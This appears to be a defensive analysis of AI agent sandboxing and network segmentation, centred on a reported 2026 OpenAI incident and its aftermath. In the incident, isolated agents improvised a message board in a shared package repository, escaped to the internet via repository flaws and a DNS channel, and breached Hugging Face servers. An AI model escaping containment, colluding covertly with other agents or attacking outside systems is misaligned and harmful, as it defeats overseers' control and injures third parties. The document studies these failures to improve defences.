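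The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A firm that relies on noticing the web reader's attempts to contact the records agent should therefore make a forbidden connection on purpose and check whether anyone receives an alert, since a security team can't respond to a log entry that nobody reads.

An agent that audits a network needs limits too, because it builds up a list of the network's weaknesses and may need more access than the agents it is checking. Running the audit on a copy of the network, as AISI did, avoids most of the danger to the working system. The copy has to be kept up to date, however, or the audit will miss rules recently added to the real network.

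### Official guidance and a vendor's survey

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends microsegmentation, which means setting network rules for each workload instead of for whole subnets. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One* (2025) is for federal civilian agencies adopting zero trust, an approach in which no request is allowed solely because of its place in the network. CISA says microsegmentation exposes fewer targets to attack, reduces lateral movement, and makes monitoring easier because each group of systems is small.

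In addition to a list of permitted addresses, CISA's version of the guidance would have the enforcing device consider attributes, meaning facts about a connection's context, both when the connection begins and while it continues. Organisations can enforce the rules in a host, a database, an application, the virtualisation software or a dedicated device. The approach resembles the sidecar design of Tran and colleagues and has the same weakness if the agents supply the attributes themselves.

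The first part of CISA's microsegmentation guidance covers concepts and planning. CISA said it would follow with a technical guide containing detailed scenarios, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Part One of Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2025). Engineers need that detail to turn the principle of microsegmentation into rules.

Evidence of enthusiasm for microsegmentation is easier to find than evidence of its use. In a 2025 survey of 145 IT and security professionals by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 96% called microsegmentation extremely or very important for cyber defence. The result appeared in an article in Security Informed (2025) promoting Zero Networks, which sells microsegmentation, and on Business Wire, a press release service.

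The 96% figure doesn't show how many respondents had segmented their networks, let alone their agents. Most security professionals would probably also call tested backups very important, including many who have never tested theirs. To measure adoption, a survey would have to ask for something countable, such as the share of workloads under a default-deny policy. For agents, it could ask how many of the possible paths between them a firm has blocked, and when someone last tested a blocked path.

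### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

Buyers have a related problem, because "sandbox" can mean many different things. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a proposed standard, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy of March 2026, which divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each one. The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers compare such products.

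The layers are computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, permitted actions and monitoring. Each gets a strength score from 0 to 4. The examples here apply the scale to the network layer:

| Score | Type of enforcement | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent can connect anywhere |
| 1 | Cooperative | The settings name a proxy, but a program can ignore it |
| 2 | By software that the agent cannot bypass from inside, though an operator can reconfigure it | A filtering proxy is the only way out |
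| 3 | By the operating system's kernel, irreversible once applied | The kernel refuses the program network access |
| 4 | Structural | The sandbox has no network device |

The scale is useful mainly because it separates a score of 1 from a score of 2. A brochure might describe both arrangements as "traffic goes through a proxy", but a compromised agent can ignore the proxy in a setup that scores 1. A VPC's security groups would probably score 2, because the agent cannot change them but the firm's administrators can.

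A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely a layer's rules can distinguish between cases. The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. For example, data theft counts as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. No single product does well on every layer, so the taxonomy's advice to buyers is to combine several and take the highest score at each layer. This can overstate the protection if the products cover different activity. For example, a sandbox without a network device scores 4, but it does not restrict the agent's mail tool if that tool runs outside the sandbox.

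A high score also doesn't rule out a flaw. The TechRadar article estimates that the network boundary of OpenAI's evaluation environment in the July 2026 incident was a 2, the level the taxonomy requires against data theft, but the agents got through it. The score describes what kind of mechanism enforces a limit, not whether a particular copy of that mechanism has a bug.

The project's published scores are a weaker guide than its scale, because it rated nearly all of the 26 products from their documentation. Scored from its original description, Amazon's sandbox mode would have received a 4 for its network layer, even though it allowed name lookups. The project also supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside, and a score confirmed that way deserves much more weight from buyers.

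The TechRadar article itself points out two omissions in the taxonomy. The taxonomy does not score what happens after containment fails, such as whether credentials change automatically or someone can shut the agents down. It also does not score how quickly a person learns of a problem, only whether logs exist, so AISI's silent alerting system might have lost no points.

In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), security engineer Ashley Kingscote sets out what he wants from a sandbox in the same seven layers, but renames the credential layer "data protection". He thinks an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's machine. For tests of hacking ability, he argues for several nested layers of containment with monitoring throughout.

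The taxonomy rates each sandbox separately, so its ratings don't cover paths between agents. Two agents in highly rated sandboxes could still exchange messages through a shared repository. To find such paths, a tester would have to run a program in both sandboxes at once and try to pass a message between them through every service they share.

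## Incident reports: separated agents that shared a service

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes began exchanging messages through a package repository they could all use. Some of them later reached the internet through flaws in the repository's software, and in July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report describes the network in enough detail to work out which boundaries held.

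### One repository behind every sandbox

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation task in its own container, a closed-off environment for running programs. The agent inside could use tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately, with rules that varied by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central cache. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone, but for some tasks it gave agents a tool for delegating work to one another.

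Programs often need packages from the public internet, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, inside the research environment. The containers could connect to this repository but not to public registries, and the repository fetched packages from outside when the containers needed them. This arrangement is sensible because only the repository needs an outside connection.

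The network permitted no direct connections between containers or from a container to the internet. However, the containers could connect to the repository, and the repository could connect to the internet. The agents were therefore isolated from one another only if the repository passed nothing between its users, and from the internet only if it fetched nothing but packages.

OpenAI had given the agents shared login credentials for the repository, which let them write files as well as download packages. One agent could therefore leave a file for another to read without either exploiting a flaw. Getting to the internet was harder and depended on faults in the repository's software.

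### From the first message to the rebuild

Agents had written a file to the repository by 20 April. The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a data file that it needed but could not reach. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and started adding their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the repository, partly by using information from these messages. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache, a service for reading the web, to write data to Hugging Face.

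Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. By 17 June, agents were also exchanging messages on a second copy of the repository.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the repository |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network, but the evaluation continues |
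| 4 July | The agents' traffic overloads the repository, which stops working |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds signs of a takeover and takes the repository offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI puts a rebuilt repository into service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message channel |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
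| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and responders begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the Hugging Face incident |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to stop the agents. Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation and found that its agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They treated the incident as the takeover of one server, when it was also a failure of isolation between sandboxes.

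OpenAI took 68 days from the first message to detect the wider activity. The alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual use of the repository's access rights in an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

### Why removing the credential did not end the messages

During the rebuild, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and restricted the kinds of request they could make. The rebuild also erased the old messages. The new repository went into service early on 6 July. Just under 47 hours later, and at most a day after the evaluations resumed, an agent used it to reach an outside website. Agents had a working message channel again by that afternoon.

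The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the requests that created the new channel as unauthenticated. The repository accepted them from callers who had not logged in, so taking away a password would not have stopped them. The network still allowed the agents to connect to the repository because they needed packages, and other agents could see some of what their requests left behind.

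Stricter passwords might have closed this channel, but even read-only access to the package cache would not have kept the agents apart. The cache keeps a copy of what one client requests so that the next client gets it faster, which means a download can leave a trace that another client can observe. If 1,200 agents can all leave and find traces in one cache, it connects 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 directed pairs, even if the firewall blocks all direct traffic between agents.

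OpenAI could have removed the channel by giving each run its own copy of the repository, or a fixed set of packages that no request can alter. Both options use more storage, and the second also prevents agents from installing anything their operators did not expect. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to the repository, and later removed the repository from that environment.

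Erasing the messages also did not remove the agents' trained tendency to improvise message channels. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity during the weeks when the first message board existed. Its review found that agents in training sometimes improvised such channels and that training reinforced the behaviour.

### A direct connection refused, an indirect one allowed

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. It then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it connected through the repository instead. The controls still worked after the sandbox had failed, but they could not stop traffic to a destination that OpenAI had approved.

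From there, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to solve their evaluation tasks by unintended means, and that none of OpenAI's customer data was affected.

Most of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board may have had no solution. The evaluation, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks on finding and using software flaws, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A simple precaution for firms is to give their agents an accepted way to report that a task cannot be done.

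The message board also weakened the boundary with the internet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 such agents, two would succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. The other 19,998 would stay inside, unless they shared a message board where the first to succeed could tell them all how to get out. Separating agents therefore also protects the outer boundary, because each agent has to find the gap for itself.

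### Counting the agents

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

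OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. The 700 agents that took part in the attack were the great majority of those using the board at the time. Some of the other 500 users declined to take part, but most were not using the board then.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Their message records come from one part of the repository. OpenAI estimates that this part held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the repository, but agents also shared some data through outside services.

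Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for the researchers to read everything themselves. They left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and found that these agents made errors and showed poor judgement. The figure of 1,200 is probably more reliable than the 700, because it is easier to tell which agents posted messages than which took part in an attack.

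### OpenAI's redesign

In its August report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access was not enough, because workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links that offered transitive paths. Its new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. The network changes answer specific failures in the incident:

| Change | How it works | Failure it answers |
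|---|---|---|
| No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work | These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only for tasks that need it | The repository had its own connection to the internet |
| Two independent network layers | One set of controls works at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster of machines | Agents took over the machine beneath a sandbox |
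| Boundaries that workloads cannot change | Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls stop a workload or captured service from opening new outbound paths | Agents with stolen rights created public entry points to internal systems |
| Hardened or removed shared services | OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces each service that workloads can still reach | The repository was both a meeting place and an exit |
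| Layered detection | Several independent monitors report attempts to get around the rules and also check approved connections for intrusion, data theft and unusual volume | Early alerts did not stop the agents |

High-risk code must also run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host more strongly than an ordinary container does. Less risky research can also use the cached service, including to fetch live pages, but only after case-by-case approval.

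The second network layer adds less protection than it appears to unless OpenAI also deals with the shared services. In July, the agents left through a repository that they were allowed to contact, and two firewalls that both list it as approved will let that traffic through every time. A second layer helps more against forbidden connections that a firewall lets through by mistake. If each layer wrongly lets through one in 100 and their faults are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both. For failures like the one in July, the useful changes are hardening or removing the shared service and cutting its internet connection.

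For detection, OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that trigger an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that regularly test whether the controls work. It also uses models to read agents' written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. People who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have pushed them to pause on 27 June, when the evidence was available and the default was to carry on.

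OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight and then tested them on the same incident, which the earlier monitors had failed to cover. Their performance on a new incident will be more informative.

OpenAI clearly forbids high-risk workloads from accessing the internet through a third party, but it has not announced an equally clear rule against separate runs sharing a service that keeps traces of their requests. The cached internet service could become another channel between runs if several of them use the same copy and can change its contents.

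In the five-agent firm, the coder would get its own virtual machine and a fixed package store with no internet connection. The sandbox and the VPC would each block all of the coder's traffic except what it needs to reach the store and answer the planner, and the coder couldn't change either set of rules. A programmer would have to add new packages to the store by hand, which would probably burden a small firm more than the extra firewall.

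### What later tests confirmed

A serious gap appeared in the redesign within a month. On 20 September, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web used its environment's name server to exchange questions and answers with a chatbot on the public internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically, and OpenAI ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

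The name server is easy to overlook because few people think of it as an internet connection. But BeyondTrust had reported a similar gap in Amazon's code sandbox six months earlier. OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent, and limited the names that agents can look up. It had announced the two-layer principle in August, but its safety argument for this run still relied on an incomplete restriction.

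OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models and had teams of its own agents attack the defences. It reported the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes a new design based on offline environments and several layers of defence. Training had resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred.

Before the repairs, the attacking agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries, so the problem seen in May continued after the repository was gone. The causes were unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration of its own services.

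One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs include. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A firm that installed every official update would still have had the flaw in September.

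According to The Tribune, OpenAI also says that the tests found no way out that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. The tests could still have found a hidden route that was hard to use, or an easy one that triggered an alarm. An easy route that triggers an alarm is tolerable only if someone stops the run quickly, which did not happen on 20 September.

The redesigned network is in use, and OpenAI has improved it by attacking it, but nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the repaired version. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

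### Other companies' incidents, and who reported them

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached real systems during hacking exercises hosted by an outside company. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that the prompt said the models had no internet access, although the machines did have it. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had got into systems at three companies in May. These cases provide little evidence about the strength of network isolation, and in Anthropic's case the boundary described in the prompt did not exist.

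These cases also show how such incidents become public. Google confirmed its case only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, and said it had not published it partly because the model had stopped. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. A public wiki is also a shared service, but no company controls both the wiki and the agents, so the wiki's owner has little reason to watch for agents.

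OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only a few of these cases have a detailed public account. The published incidents are a poor guide to how often separation fails, because they overrepresent cases with an outside victim, who has its own records and reasons to speak. If two companies' agents exchanged notes in an internal repository without harming anyone else, and the companies fixed the problem quietly, the public would not hear about it.

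OpenAI wrote the main account of its own incident and limited the independent one, but parts of OpenAI's account are hard to doubt. Hugging Face had disclosed its incident before OpenAI knew of any connection, and the two companies' investigations then found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account. OpenAI also had little to gain from inventing the ignored alert of 27 June. Its explanations of the agents' behavior deserve more caution, because outsiders cannot check the training records behind them.

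A single incident can prove that a path existed, but it usually can't show which of several faults mattered most. In this one, the agents shared a credential while the repository accepted requests without a login, had unknown software flaws and could reach the internet. The July rebuild comes closest to an experiment. OpenAI removed the credential, blocked the known flaws and restarted the evaluations, but the messages and internet access both returned within about two days, so the credential and known flaws were not the whole cause. Giving each agent a separate repository would have been a more useful comparison, but nobody tried it.

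### A bad sandbox, a weak allowlist or a limit of sandboxing

Commentators disagree about what to blame. In TechRadar, the chief executive of Coder blames poorly built sandboxes. He argues that many lack ordinary network protections, such as access controls and separated privileges, and that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. Much of OpenAI's account supports him, especially the shared credential. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI rebuilt the repository in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to gain control of one of OpenAI's machines.

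However, "properly configured" is easier to define after an incident than before. The containers had no direct internet access, packages came through an internal mirror, and the outbound controls worked when an agent tested them. An auditor who checked one sandbox at a time could have approved this design, and would have found a reason to reject it only by checking what all the sandboxes shared.

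GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) blames how people think about allowlists. When they add a destination, they usually consider what data could leave through it. GitLab argues that they should also consider what the destination can reach, because an agent that takes it over gains the same access. The same risk exists wherever untrusted code runs behind an allowlist, including on the servers that automatically build and test a company's software.

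GitLab, which sells a software development platform, recommends four changes:

1. Block the repository functions that a client never needs for downloading packages, such as administration.
2. Let the repository connect only to the package registries it serves.
3. Monitor it for unusual behaviour, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers or many requests for packages that don't exist.
4. Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet.

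The second change is the most valuable because it would have removed most of what the agents gained by taking over the repository. But GitLab wrote two weeks before OpenAI's full report and focused on the escape to the internet. GitLab describes an agent that got out within an hour, whereas the timeline in the later report begins in April. None of GitLab's four changes separates the agents from one another. Even if the repository had no flaws and could reach only the official registries, one agent could still leave a note there for another, although the third change might reveal it.

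The most pessimistic view is that sandboxes cannot contain capable agents. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for an agent with strong hacking skills, because it has too many features to attack. The events of 9 July are consistent with this, but Anthropic's standard virtual machines and containers held up. The difference may be in the agents, since OpenAI's were working on hacking tasks with some of their safeguards switched off. Schneier's conclusion supports placing a second barrier outside the virtual machine. On 9 July, the outside barrier did refuse the direct connection.

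Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a different problem, which stronger isolation would not solve. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He then considers personal agents that belong to different people and are connected by email, Slack or shared documents. Malicious text that takes over one agent could make it send the text to the next, as a computer worm spreads. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on such text, but that nobody has yet seen such a worm in use.

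His comparison fits ordinary firms better than it fits OpenAI's evaluations. An agent that solves a set problem needs no contact with other agents, so OpenAI could remove the repository and keep the evaluation. A firm can't remove mail from a mail agent, because the agent needs it to do its job. The agent has to share the mail service with millions of strangers, some of whom will soon be agents too, and every message in its inbox has come through a permitted path.

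For agents like that, the firm has to limit what they may do with a permitted connection. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from authority, which covers what the agent may do there. It recommends tying each action to a particular user, resource and condition, and letting permissions narrow but never expand when one agent delegates to another. For example, the firm's mail agent might be allowed to read all incoming mail but send only to the sales team, with the mail server enforcing the restriction. An injected instruction could still reach the sales staff, but the mail agent could not pass it on to another company's agents.
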